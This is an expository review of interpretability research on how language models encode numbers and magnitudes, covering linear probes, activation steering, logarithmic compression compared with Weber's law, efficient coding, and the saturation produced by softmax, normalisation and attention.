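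To test whether Mistral-7B uses the probe's direction for its answer, Zhu and colleagues scaled the probe's weight vector to length two and added it to the model's activations at every token it generated while solving 1,000 four-digit sums. This worked best across layers 14 to 19, where it made the answer larger in 73% of cases, well above the control. In early layers it turned the output into nonsense, and in late layers it had no effect. Subtracting the vector to make answers smaller gave a similar pattern.

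Steering counted as a success if the answer went up by any amount. In one case the correct sum was 6,455 and the steered model answered 12,515, but 6,456 would also have counted. The 73% success rate therefore measures order but not spacing.

An appendix to the same paper describes a test that is relevant to spacing. Zhu and colleagues added a vector calculated to raise the probe's reading by a chosen amount, but the model still gave its original answer. They suggested that adding a vector moves the activation out of the region where valid activations lie, and that a rotation might be needed to keep it there. The added vector may also have been too small, or later layers may read the answer from somewhere else. Whatever the reason, a fixed change in the reading did not produce the corresponding change in the answer that uniform steering requires.

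### Readable magnitudes and spoken answers

*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* applies the same log₂ probes to numbers in two notations, such as 580 and 5.7 × 10². A single probe trained on both notations recovered the numbers from Mistral-7B with an R² above 0.998 and a median error of 2.3%. This suggests a common magnitude direction, but probes trained on one notation transferred badly to the other, with an R² of 0.56 one way and 0.34 the other way. The probe trained on both may be combining two directions, one per notation. On numbers in real scientific papers, the R² fell to 0.51 and the median error rose to 19%.

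The study also tested seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on which of two numbers in different notations was larger. The models were right 50 to 70% of the time, while a linear classifier on the activation at the end of the same question was right 93 to 99% of the time. Part of this gap comes from the prompt, which contained a single worked example. Llama-2-7B chose whichever position had held the right answer in that example, and all the models improved with more examples. Still, the activations contained linearly readable information that the models were not using to answer.

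When two numbers were within about 15% of each other, comparing their magnitude readings was no better than guessing, but the classifier usually remained more accurate, so it did not depend on comparing the readings. Training the models to make the comparison between the numbers more readable raised their average accuracy after fine-tuning from 91.6% to 94.8%. Doing the same for log-magnitude did not help, perhaps because it was already so easy to read. The study did not steer the models, so it does not show whether they use the magnitude direction at all.

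### Separate directions and maps between them

If each quantity has its own direction, different properties of the same number should have different directions. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) tested this in *The Representational Geometry of Number* by giving four models short sentences that used the numbers 1 to 9 in counting, comparison, arithmetic and other tasks. In Qwen2.5-Math, a model trained on mathematical text, they fitted one axis for magnitude and drew another between the average representations of odd and even numbers. The angle between these axes was 88.8°, almost a right angle. The angle between the magnitude axis and the axis from primes to composites was 68.8°.

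Both angles depend partly on the choice of numbers. The odd numbers from 1 to 9 have a mean of 5, and so do the even ones, so any effect of magnitude cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. The primes in the range have a mean of 4.25 and the composites 6.75, so magnitude does not cancel and the axis tilts. Unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular by default. The result fits separate linear directions for magnitude and parity, but it was to be expected anyway.

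Hu and colleagues also compared the arrangement of the nine numbers across tasks. The main directions for one task usually captured less than 20% of the variance in another, but the arrangements matched closely after rotation and rescaling, with an average mismatch of 0.010 compared with at least 0.077 for shuffled numbers. Canonical correlation, which finds the best-matching weighted sums in two sets of activations, was typically 0.80 to 0.90. Both methods fit linear maps between codes, which can match two curves as well as two lines, so these results don't show that the numbers lie along a straight line. The similarities between numbers showed the pattern that psychologists associate with a logarithmically compressed number line.

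In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) tested such maps by intervening on Gemma4-12B, a model that accepts text and images. For sums and differences up to 99, they trained a small set of directions so that swapping an activation's coordinates along them swapped the model's answer. When they reused directions learned from text on images of the same problems, or the reverse, they recovered 53% of the effect. Adding a rotation and one change of scale raised this to 91%. So the change from one answer to another has much the same geometry in both formats, and the intervention is stronger evidence for this than a correlation between activations would be.

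But the swaps needed 22 directions, the smallest number tried that kept at least 90% of the best result in every condition. Each swap also used the difference between two real activations, so the method never required one fixed vector to work from every starting point. A quantity that needs 22 directions to control an answer between 0 and 99 does not have a single direction in the sense of h(x) = c + x·v, even if one weighted sum can approximate its size.

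### Which sense of "linear" survives

Of the three senses, the evidence supports linear readability, across many quantities and models and on held-out examples. For plain numbers, it supports a linear readout of log-magnitude. None of these studies establishes even spacing, and the log-magnitude readout is a reason to doubt it. The steering results don't establish uniform steering either, but they support the weaker claim that pushing one way along a direction tends to raise the answer and pushing the other way tends to lower it. Zhou and colleagues came closest to controlling the size of the change, for a linguistic preference. The one attempt to shift the readout of a number by a set amount did not change the model's answer.

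## Logarithmic and power-law compression

Zhu and colleagues' log₂ probes were successful, so a model's own number line may be logarithmic. Two later studies measured how numbers are spaced in activation space, and both found that large numbers are closer together than small ones. Both studies took their hypotheses from psychologists, who had long argued for a similar compression in people and animals.

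### Codes with shrinking steps

On a logarithmic line, equal ratios are equal distances. A power code replaces the logarithm with a power of x:

h(x) = c + x^β·v, with β between 0 and 1

Suppose a code places a quantity x at position x^β along a line. If β is 1, equal steps in x are evenly spaced. If β is 0.5, the positions are square roots, so 1, 4, 9 and 16 are evenly spaced. As β approaches 0, the spacing becomes logarithmic, because (x^β − 1)/β approaches log x, and subtracting 1 and dividing by β only shift and stretch the line.

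These codes differ in how far the activation moves each time the number grows tenfold. In a power code, each tenfold increase moves the activation 10^β times as far as the previous one. That ratio is 10 for a linear code, about 3.2 for a square-root code and 1 for a logarithmic one. A ratio below 1 means the code compresses more strongly than a logarithm and the activation approaches a limit.

### Weber's law and its two explanations

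Weber's law holds that the smallest difference people can reliably detect between two quantities grows in proportion to the quantities themselves. *Weber's Law as the emergent phenomenon of choices based on global inhibition* (2025) writes it as:

ΔI / I = k

Here I is the smaller quantity, ΔI is the difference needed for a fixed chance of comparing the two correctly, and k is the Weber fraction. If k is 0.2, telling 120 dots from 100 is as hard as telling 12 from 10.

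The obvious explanation is a logarithmic mental scale, but an evenly spaced one works too. Dehaene (2007), in *Symbols and quantities in parietal cortex*, sets out both models. In the logarithmic model, seeing n dots produces a noisy internal reading centred on log n, with the same standard deviation w for every n. In the evenly spaced model, the reading is centred on n itself, and its standard deviation is w·n. In either case, a person comparing two numbers picks the one with the larger reading. If r is the larger number divided by the smaller, the chance of being right is:

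logarithmic code, constant noise: Φ( log r / (√2·w) )

even code, proportional noise: Φ( (r − 1) / (w·√(1 + r²)) )

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Both formulas depend only on the ratio r, so both give Weber's law. They also give nearly the same numbers. For w = 0.15, which is typical of human adults:

| Larger ÷ smaller | Logarithmic code, constant noise | Even code, proportional noise |
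|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 67.3% | 67.3% |
| 1.25 | 85.4% | 85.1% |
| 1.5 | 97.2% | 96.8% |
| 2 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The models make nearly the same predictions because a comparison depends only on the distance between two readings relative to their noise. Compressing the upper end of the scale shrinks both the distances and the noise there, so their ratio barely changes. Which comparisons a person gets right therefore cannot show how their mental scale is spaced.

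Psychologists disagree about whether the evidence can show that people represent number on a logarithmic scale rather than a linear one. *Response to Comment on "Log or Linear?"* (Dehaene, Izard and colleagues, 2009) defended an experiment in which the Mundurucu, an Amazonian people, placed numbers along a line. Participants who could count in Portuguese spaced Portuguese number words evenly, but they spaced dots and Mundurucu number words logarithmically. Critics had suggested that people might place numbers by similarity, which depends on ratios even if the underlying scale is linear. Dehaene and colleagues accepted that the two models often predict the same behaviour but argued that the shape of the noise should differ, because noise that is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale is skewed on a linear one. They reported that the evidence so far, including recordings from monkeys' neurons,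 favoured the logarithmic scale. The psychologist Randy Gallistel had already objected that neurons reading a linear code with proportional noise would show the same skew. Dehaene thought this objection led to an infinite regress, since one could always suppose that another linear code lay behind the recorded one.

According to *The Approximate Number System Acuity Redefined* (2015), the models are equivalent only if accuracy is the sole measure, and the evenly spaced model fails to fit accuracy and response times together. Recordings from neurons do not always tell the models apart. *Categorical Representation of Numerosity in the Pigeon Entopallium* (2026) reports how well pigeons' neurons distinguished pairs of numbers, divided by the distance between the numbers. Of the scales tested for measuring that distance, a logarithmic scale gave the most uniform results. But this is the pattern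 Weber's law describes, and proportional noise would explain it equally well.

With a language model, a researcher can avoid much of this difficulty by recording the activation for each number and measuring the spacing directly. The same prompt gives the same activation every time, so "noise" can only mean variation due to the surrounding words. But logarithmic spacing does not guarantee that the model's comparisons will follow Weber's law, because they also depend on how much the activations scatter and how later layers use them.

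### Spreading resolution by frequency

The usual explanation for a logarithmic scale is efficient coding, the theory that sensory systems use limited resources to transmit as much information as possible about what they usually encounter. Ganguli and Simoncelli (2014), in *Efficient Sensory Encoding and Bayesian Inference with Heterogeneous Neural Populations*, worked this out for N neurons that share a fixed budget of activity, each responding most strongly to its own preferred value. If p(x) is how often the value x occurs, the density of neurons that conveys the most information, to a close approximation, is N·p(x). Common values get many narrowly tuned neurons and rare values get a few broad ones. A value's position on the resulting scale is the number of neurons whose preferred values lie below it:

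position of x = N × (share of all occurrences that are below x)

smallest detectable difference at x ∝ 1/p(x)

If the frequency of a number x falls as 1/x, the numbers from 1 to 10 are as common in total as those from 10 to 100 or from 100 to 1,000. Each range therefore gets the same number of neurons and the same length of scale, which makes the code logarithmic. The smallest detectable difference is then proportional to x, which is Weber's law. If frequency falls more slowly, as x^−a with a below 1, adding up the frequencies gives a power code with exponent 1 − a.

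These results depend on what the system optimises. Ganguli and Simoncelli also solved the case in which it minimises a bound on average squared error. The smallest detectable difference is then proportional to p(x)^(−1/4), so with 1/x frequencies it grows only as the fourth root of x. A line with constant noise and that sensitivity would place x at a position proportional to x^0.75, which is closer to even spacing than to logarithmic spacing.

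If resolution follows frequency, it might also change with the task. *Endogenous precision of the number sense* (2026) reports an experiment in which people compared averages of numbers drawn from a narrow or a wide range. In the narrow range they did about as well with large averages as with small ones, while in the wide range they seemed to do somewhat better with small ones. This is weak evidence that resolution changes with the task, because a fixed logarithmic scale would also have less effect over a narrow range.

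It is less clear why the theory should apply to a language model, which has no nerve impulses to conserve. Cacioli suggests that space in the activation could be the scarce resource, since numbers share it with everything else the model represents. But this is a conjecture that Ganguli and Simoncelli's derivation does not cover.

### Numbers near powers of ten

AlQuabeh and colleagues measured compression in six language models. They used the numbers 1 to 20 and bands of forty numbers around larger powers of ten, such as 81 to 120 and 981 to 1,020. Each prompt contained three examples of a number copied across an equals sign, followed by a new number and another equals sign. They recorded the activation at the last equals sign and kept only the numbers that the model copied correctly.

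They then projected the activations onto their first principal component, averaged the positions within each band and fitted the ratio between successive steps. They write this ratio, their scaling index, as β, but it corresponds to 10^β in the notation used above, so 1 means logarithmic spacing and 10 means even spacing. For each model they reported the layer where the first component explained the most variance.

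They ran the same analysis on random strings of letters with lengths matched to the numbers, and they repeated the analysis of numbers with partial least squares (PLS), which chooses a direction using the labels. The rank correlations below show how well the positions followed the true order:

| Model | Numbers, PCA: rank correlation | Numbers, PCA: index | Letters, PCA: rank correlation | Letters, PCA: index | Numbers, PLS: index |
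|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 1.21 | 2.62 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 1.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 14.87 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 2.00 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.93 | 1.33 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 1.93 |

With PCA, every index for numbers is far below 10. Mistral-7B's spacing is almost exactly logarithmic, and the spacing in LLaMA-2-7B, Pythia-2.8B and GPT-2 Large is more compressed still. Even an index of 1.33 corresponds to a power code with an exponent of only 0.12, although AlQuabeh and colleagues describe the models with higher values as approaching linear spacing. LLaMA-3.1-8B's numbers are so poorly ordered along the component that their spacing means little.

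Each band's numbers are on average about one digit longer than those of the band before, so a model that represented only the length of a number, in equal steps, would have an index close to 1 without representing magnitude. AlQuabeh and colleagues used the letter strings to check for this. The first component explained 31 to 60% of the variance for numbers and only 16 to 24% for letters, which they took as a sign that numbers form a line and letter strings do not. In GPT-2 Large, the letter strings were in almost no order, so length is an unlikely explanation. But in Pythia-2.8B, the letter strings were nearly as well ordered as the numbers and had almost the same index, so length alone could have produced the result.

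### Why a fitted projection hides compression

The PLS indices are higher than the PCA indices in all six models because PLS finds the direction whose positions vary most closely with x, and the largest numbers dominate x. For Mistral-7B, the index rises from 1.05 with PCA to 14.87 with PLS, which is beyond even spacing, although it varied widely between runs.

Suppose a network represents four groups of numbers, at 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, with equally strong directions at right angles to one another. The groups are all equally far apart, so this code contains no order or spacing. PLS with one component computes its direction by multiplying each group's activation by that group's distance from the mean label and adding the results. The mean is 2,777.5, so the weights are −2,767.5, −2,677.5, −1,777.5 and 7,222.5. Because the groups' directions are at right angles, each group's position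 along the new direction is its own weight. The steps between groups are therefore 90, 900 and 9,000, and the index is exactly 10, because PLS has copied the spacing of the labels.

Real activations lie somewhere between this example and a single line. If the numbers lay on a straight line with logarithmic spacing, any projection would show the same spacing up to scale, and PCA and PLS would agree. Their disagreement shows that the activations vary with the number in more than one direction. A linear probe for x can use the other directions to make its output closer to linear in x.

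PCA does not use the labels, so it cannot make this error. However, its first component captures only part of the code, and here it left 40 to 69% of the variance unexplained. The first component can also distort the spacing of points along a curve, as the linear probe did on the half circle.

AlQuabeh and colleagues also applied PLS to people's birth years and the populations of places. The clearest result was for birth years in LLaMA-3.1-8B, with a rank correlation of 0.84 and an index of 0.50, which they interpreted as strong compression. But for this test they divided the range of answers into four groups instead of using powers of ten, so an index of 1 no longer means logarithmic. If the groups were four equal stretches of the years 1000 to 2000, a logarithmic encoding would give an index of about 0.84, and 0.50 would mean much stronger compression than that. If each group instead contained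 the same number of people, the groups for recent periods would probably be closer together in time, and the steps between groups would shrink even if the model spaced years evenly.

### Distances between 26 numbers

Cacioli avoided having to choose a projection by comparing distances between whole activations. The main models were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Cacioli put each of 26 numbers into five simple sentences and averaged the activations to get one centroid per number. The numbers were 1 to 10, 15, the tens from 20 to 100, and 150, 200, 300, 500, 700 and 1,000. A second set contained 19 durations from one second to a year, and a third contained 14 distances from one metre to 1,000 kilometres.

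For each layer, Cacioli tried to predict the distance d between two centroids from three formulas:

- linear: d = a + b·|x₁ − x₂|
- logarithmic: d = a + b·|log x₁ − log x₂|
- power: d = a + b·|x₁^β − x₂^β|

The logarithmic formula fitted better than the linear one in all 96 cases (three kinds of magnitude in the upper 16 layers of each of two models), with both measures of distance. For numbers in Llama's best layers, it explained 83 to 88% of the variance in the distances, compared with 14 to 32% for the linear formula. The fitted exponent for numbers was about 0.01 in both models, so each tenfold increase covers about 2% more distance than the one before. For durations, the power formula fitted best in 9 of Llama's 16 layers and 4 of Mistral's, which suggests somewhat weaker compression.

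Cacioli also compared the rank order of the distances. If distance depended only on |x₁ − x₂| and increased with it, their rank correlation would be perfect, whether the numbers were evenly spaced along a line or distance levelled off for large differences. In Llama's best layers this correlation was 0.51 to 0.69, while the correlation with the difference in logarithms was 0.93 to 0.96. The distance between two numbers' representations therefore depends on roughly where the numbers are in the range as well as on the difference between them.

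As Cacioli acknowledges, other smooth compressions would give similar correlations, so the result does not show that the model stores a logarithm specifically. The constant a in each formula also allows any two numbers to be some distance apart regardless of their size, so the formulas can fit even if the centroids do not lie on one line. Cacioli planned to look for periodic structure only if the fits were poor, and they were not, so the search was not done. The sample would have revealed little of it anyway, since every number above 15 ends in zero.

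Several controls support the claim that the distances reflect magnitude. The number of digits had a real effect, but it explained only 8 to 15% of the variance left over by log-magnitude (its partial R²), while log-magnitude explained 55 to 63% of the variance left over by the number of digits. This is better evidence than the letter strings that length doesn't explain the distances. Small numbers are also more common in text, so Cacioli tested whether the models might be separating common words from rare ones, using 26 nouns that closely matched the numbers in how probable the model found them. Distances between the nouns correlated with their meaning at 0.41 to 0.66, but with their frequency at only 0.04 to 0.17.

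The results for durations and distances are less secure. The models placed different amounts in the same unit closer together than equal amounts in different units, so "120 seconds" was not particularly close to "2 minutes". Seconds, minutes, hours and days form a rough logarithmic scale, so a model that only kept these unit words in order could produce much of the observed pattern. Cacioli's preregistered plan called for repeating the test with a single unit if this happened, but Cacioli did not do so.

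Zhu and colleagues trained all their probes on log₂(x) and did not compare logarithmic targets with linear ones. Cacioli incorrectly reports that they found linear targets suited their probes better, and claims to resolve a conflict with their work that did not exist.

### Comparisons that did not follow the geometry

Cacioli planned to test three main hypotheses, and the results supported only the one about geometry. Another was that the models would obey Weber's law when comparing quantities in different formats, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama's accuracy did depend on the ratio, rising from 75.2% when the larger quantity was 1.05 times the smaller to 89.2% when it was three times the smaller. Its estimated Weber fraction was 0.20, within the human range of 0.10 to 0.25, but the confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 0.36. Mistral's accuracy depended more on the absolute difference,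 and its Weber fraction was 0.53. Even with plain digits, Mistral was right only half the time, because its answers depended on the position of the option.

Llama resembles a human observer less than its Weber fraction suggests. If it compared noisy readings on a logarithmic scale with a Weber fraction of 0.20, it would be right 57% of the time at a ratio of 1.05 and almost always at a ratio of three. Its actual accuracy varies much less. It seems to have an exact method that usually works on close pairs, and to make errors unrelated to how close the quantities are, such as misreading a phrase. A third instruction-trained model, Qwen-2.5-7B, which Cacioli added later, had a similar Weber fraction of 0.18, though it answered with much more confidence than Llama. The interval around that estimate, from 0.04 to 1.53, is too wide for the resemblance to people to mean much.

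Both main models performed at chance on durations and distances (47 to 50% accuracy), even though those magnitudes also had logarithmic geometry. Cacioli concludes that geometry doesn't guarantee competence. The mixed units are a simpler explanation, because comparing 200 days with a year requires converting units as well as judging magnitude.

The remaining hypothesis, that precision would fall as magnitude rises, held for numbers in Llama, but not for numbers in Mistral or for distances in either model. These failures are weak evidence about compression, because Cacioli defined precision as one divided by the gap between neighbouring values. On a logarithmic line, 100 and 101 are much closer together than 1 and 2, so for consecutive numbers this measure should rise with magnitude.

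Cacioli then tested whether the models use the logarithmic direction by fitting a probe for log-magnitude, shifting activations along the probe's direction during 200 comparisons, and measuring how much the probability of the answer changed. Ten random directions served as a baseline. A first attempt with plain digits failed because the models were already almost perfect on those questions. With the mixed formats, shifting layer 5 of Llama changed the probability by an average of 2.8 percentage points, 4.1 times as much as random shifts did. At layer 23, where the distances fitted a logarithm best, the effect was only 1.2 times that of random shifts. The contrast between layers was much weaker in Mistral, where the effect was 2.9 times that of random shifts in an early layer and 2.3 times in the layer with the clearest geometry.

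Cacioli interprets this as early layers using magnitude for the comparison and later layers organising it for other purposes. Alternatively, the information may have moved to another token by the later layers. When Zhu and colleagues patched Mistral-7B during addition, changing the activations at the numbers strongly affected the answer before layer 14 but had little effect after layer 20, where the answer depended on the last token of the prompt. If Llama works in a similar way and Cacioli shifted activations at the numbers, layer 23 would be too late to affect the answer. The numbers could still be neatly arranged there even if the rest of the network no longer used them. The probe's direction is also uncertain, because Cacioli fitted it to only 26 values.

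*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) examines an earlier stage of a comparison, fitting a logarithm to the first number's position along one direction at layer 13. This is just before a layer with what the paper calls a transport head, an attention head that presumably carries information about the number to where the model needs it. The logarithmic shape therefore seems to be present in that model while the number is still in use.

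### Number frequencies in the training text

The compression apparently comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Cacioli found equally clear compression in the base version of Llama-3-8B, which had not been trained to follow instructions and answered the comparison questions at chance. Under efficient coding, the compression would result from how often different numbers appear in the pretraining text.

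To check this, Cacioli counted about six million mentions of whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 in half a million documents from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Frequency fell roughly as x^−0.77. Cacioli considers this close enough to 1/x, and says that Ganguli and Simoncelli's theory gives approximately logarithmic compression for any exponent between 0.5 and 1.5. But their formula gives a square-root code at 0.5 and a code that approaches a limit at 1.5. At 0.77 it gives a power code with an exponent of 0.23, in which each tenfold increase covers about 1.7 times the distance of the one before. The models' exponent is 0.01, so they compress numbers considerably more than the theory predicts from these frequencies. The counts are also only a proxy for the text on which Llama and Mistral trained.

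A smooth curve is a simplification. *The compositional nature of number concepts* (2025) notes that frequencies jump at multiples of ten, and that the numbers next to them are often about ten times rarer. A model that followed these jumps would give 50 roughly ten times as much room as 51, but a sample made up almost entirely of round numbers could not show this.

Comparing the number lines of models trained on different text is a stronger test. *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models* (Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues, 2026) counted how often whole numbers from 0 to 10,000 appear in four training collections. It then measured compression in nine base models trained on those collections, using PCA and a scaling index like that of AlQuabeh and colleagues. Where large numbers were less rare in the training text, the models compressed their number lines less, as efficient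 coding predicts. Models with less compression were also more accurate at comparing numbers.

Both results are correlational. The nine models were trained on only four collections of text, so there were only four frequency distributions to compare. Collections with more large numbers may also contain more mathematics, code or tables, any of which could itself improve a model's comparisons and change its number line. Cacioli notes that a causal test would require training models on text with altered number frequencies and everything else the same.

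## Saturation, and codes carried by vector length

A logarithmic code has no ceiling, because every tenfold increase moves the activation the same distance, but a saturating code approaches a limit. For example, h(x) = c + x/(x + 10)·v covers 50% of its total length between 0 and 10, 41% between 10 and 100, and 8% between 100 and 1,000. All larger values share the last 1%. Scatter in the activations therefore limits how many values later layers can distinguish, whereas on a logarithmic line it limits only how small a ratio they can detect.

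Some of the spacings that AlQuabeh and colleagues measured would saturate if the same pattern continued to larger numbers. In GPT-2 Large, each step between powers of ten is 0.58 times as long as the one before, so all the numbers above 1,000 would fit into a stretch 1.4 times as long as the one from 100 to 1,000. This is only weak evidence of an upper limit, because the ratio was fitted to a few powers of ten and may not hold beyond them.

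### Ceilings in the code and in the answer

A model's behaviour can level off even when its code is straight and evenly spaced. Suppose a model must answer Yes or No. Its last layer gives each option a score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. With two options, only the difference between the scores matters:

P(Yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of Yes − score of No))

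Now let the difference equal x, a quantity that the model encodes along an evenly spaced line:

| x | P(Yes) | Gain from the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | – |
| 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 points |
| 2 | 88.1% | 15.0 points |
| 3 | 95.3% | 7.2 points |
| 4 | 98.2% | 2.9 points |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1.1 points |

The activation moves equally far at every step, but the last step changes the probability only a twentieth as much as the first, so the response saturates even though the code is linear. Starting from x = −5, the probability would rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, in an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid). The same mechanism may contribute to step-like changes in a model's answer as an activation moves smoothly from one weekday to the next.

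Converting the probability to log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), removes the softmax's effect and here recovers x exactly. If the log-odds rise in a straight line, the softmax explains the ceiling. If they level off too, the limit lies earlier, either in the code or in a layer that reads it. The test needs precise probabilities near the ceiling, since 99% and 99.9% look almost the same on a graph but differ by 2.3 in log-odds.

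### Measured responses to steering strength

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured such a curve. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say various statements, some of which matched a persona such as a narcissist. They steered it with the difference between two average activations, and they also varied the number of example answers in the prompt. For a steering strength m and N examples, they modelled the result as:

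log-odds of the answer that fits the persona = a·m + b + g·N^s, with s below 1

The probability followed a sigmoid in m, as this formula predicts. Across five personas, predictions for held-out strengths correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98 on average. This is good evidence for a saturating response to a roughly linear change inside the network. However, Bigelow and colleagues fitted average probabilities, which are insensitive to departures from a straight line near 0 and 1. They also kept to the range of strengths where behaviour changed steadily in one direction (−3 to 3 for some personas and −1.5 to 1.5 for others), and the pattern broke down beyond that range.

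Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derived a similar curve for a simplified model. The model has no layers. It gives each text a freely chosen vector and multiplies that vector by a matrix to get the logits. Taimeskhanov and colleagues assumed that it had learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly, and that each possible next token belonged to exactly one concept. They then added α times the difference between the average vectors of texts with and without a target concept. Because the logits are linear in the vector, the probability of each next token z becomes:

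new P(z) ∝ old P(z) · e^(α·M(z))

M(z) is the average log-probability of z after texts with the concept, minus its average after texts without it. Summing over the target concept's tokens gives its total probability:

P(concept) = ½ · (1 + tanh(L/2)), where L is the concept's log-odds

The Yes-or-No curve can also be written as a hyperbolic tangent (tanh). L rises with α, but not always linearly, because M differs between tokens. As α increases, most tokens become more likely and then less likely, as the tokens with the largest M gain most of the probability. In this model, the activation moves evenly along a line and the logits change in proportion, so the saturation that the theorem describes is in the response rather than the code.

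They also tested eleven real language models, using concepts such as joy, depression and evil. At each strength, they sampled 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts and had another model judge whether the concept was present. The proportion of continuations judged to contain the concept was usually a sigmoidal function of strength. Some curves deviated because punctuation became the most probable next token and the text degenerated. Since a proportion can't exceed 1, the curves would level off whatever the code, so they show only that the response saturates.

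Comparing steering effects at a single strength is risky when the response saturates. In the table above, adding 1 to x raises the probability by 23 points from a starting value of 0 but by only 1 point from 4. A change of prompt can shift the starting value, making the same vector look stronger or weaker. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) compared models as chatbots with the same models as tool-using agents. In all five cases that could be scored, steering looked stronger in the agent at some strengths and weaker at others. The fitted upper limits agreed to within 0.013, but the strength needed for half the effect often differed. In one test of Qwen2.5-7B, it was 33.0 in chat and 20.6 in the agent. For OLMo-2-7B as an agent, the response rose to 0.995 at a strength of 30 but fell to about zero at 43, after the output had become incoherent. Pinto measured only behaviour,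 so the shape of the code can't be inferred from these curves.

### How normalisation bends an even line

Saturation can also begin well before the softmax. Most current transformers normalise a copy of the residual stream, rescaling it to a standard length, before passing it to each attention module and each MLP. Some models first subtract the mean of the coordinates, and a learned weight adjusts each coordinate after the rescaling. The module therefore receives the activation's direction but not its original length.

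Take an activation with two coordinates, (x, 1), where x is the quantity and 1 stands for everything else. Before normalisation, the code is perfectly straight and even. Scaling the vector to length one gives:

(x, 1) → (x, 1) / √(x² + 1)

angle from the second axis = arctan x

Going from 1 to 2 turns the vector by 18.4 degrees, while going from 10 to 20, a step ten times as long, turns it by only 2.8 degrees. The angle can never exceed 90 degrees, so the code, which was straight and evenly spaced, now saturates, with all values above 10 sharing the last 5.7 degrees and all those above 100 sharing the last 0.6.

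If a network stores a quantity as length along one direction, its large values become nearly indistinguishable to the next layer once they exceed the rest of the activation. Normalisation also shrinks the rest of the activation as the quantity grows, and at x = 10 the rest has only about a tenth of the normalised vector's length. If the quantity scales the whole activation instead, normalisation removes it completely.

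The line saturates later when the vector's other coordinates are larger. If the second coordinate is 100 instead of 1, going from 1 to 2 turns the vector by 0.57 degrees and going from 10 to 20 turns it by 5.6 degrees, or about 0.56 degrees per unit, so the spacing stays almost even. But scatter can easily hide such small turns. Using more than one direction can therefore help a network that must tell many counts apart.

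A linear probe fitted to the raw vector (x, 1) recovers x perfectly, so it does not reveal this problem. Fitting the probe to normalised activations is a better test of what the next module can read. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, compared the two in seven language models, using datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Probes on unit-length activations did about as well as probes on raw ones, and probes given only the length stayed near chance. But these concepts were all two-way distinctions, so the result does not show that a quantity with a wide range would survive normalisation equally well.

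Normalisation limits steering in the same way. Each further addition of a fixed vector rotates the activation less, because the activation already points closer to that vector's direction. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that, as steering strength grows, a transformer's logits approach a limit that depends on the steering vector but not on the prompt.

Their measurements of cross-entropy, the average penalty for assigning low probability to the true next token, support this account. In the simplified model without normalisation, the logits keep moving apart as the strength increases, so cross-entropy should eventually rise roughly in proportion to it. In real models, cross-entropy levelled off. The softmax alone would not produce this plateau, so it is evidence of saturation inside the network. But the plateau appears when researchers push activations far beyond their usual range, so it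 doesn't show that the network uses a saturating code for any quantity it normally represents.

*Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (Cho, 2026) may show a milder version of the same effect. "Some" strongly suggests "not all", while "warm" only weakly suggests "not hot". Cho steered representations of sentences containing such words towards the "not" reading and compared them with reference sentences using a measure that ignores length. When Cho steered every word with the same strength, the "not" readings became much more common in all four models, but the words' order had almost no rank correlation with the unsteered order (−0.02 to 0.05). When the strength varied by word, the correlation was 0.27 to 0.39, though this may partly reflect the strengths that Cho assigned.

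Length still has some effect in a normalised network. Aparin and Gaintseva turned activations strongly towards a concept, then made them 20% longer without changing their direction. The concept's effect on the output hardly changed, but perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, fell by a factor of about 1.8. The more likely explanation is that later layers add their outputs to the unnormalised residual stream, where a longer vector turns less with each addition. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest instead that a longer vector has more room for other information, but lengthening the whole vector does not change the proportions within it, and the next module normalises away the difference in length.

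### Repeated tokens and the limit of averaging

Attention can produce a saturating code for counts even without normalisation, because it takes weighted averages. Suppose a text consists of a start marker followed by n copies of one word, and an attention head gives every token equal weight. Its output is:

1/(n + 1) · start marker + n/(n + 1) · word

The word's share approaches 1 as n grows. Going from 1 copy to 2 raises it by 0.17, from 10 to 11 by 0.008, and from 100 to 101 by 0.0001. Many models also round values to a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers just below 1 are 0.0039 apart, so from about 15 copies onward some consecutive counts have the same value in this coordinate.

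Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, proved a more general result about the activation from which a transformer predicts the next token. If information about position fades with distance, repeating the last token of a sequence once more changes this activation by an amount that shrinks towards zero as the sequence grows. This is a saturating code in the strict sense, and it follows from the architecture. The theorem does not establish how long a sequence must be before the loss matters in a trained model. Barbero and colleagues also asked Gemini 1.5 to count the 1s in long strings. Its errors grew quickly with length, and it answered 100 far more often than any other number, which suggests rough estimation. This behaviour is compatible with the theorem but could have other causes.

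A model's answers can saturate even when its internal code for the count does not. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five small models how many times a word appeared in a list. As the list grew, Llama-3.2-1B's answers stuck at 8. Yet at every layer after the token vectors, a linear probe could still read the count, from 3 to 15, with an R² above 0.99 when tested on counts left out of the fitting. An MLP near the end of the network was writing the 8, and switching it off changed the answer.

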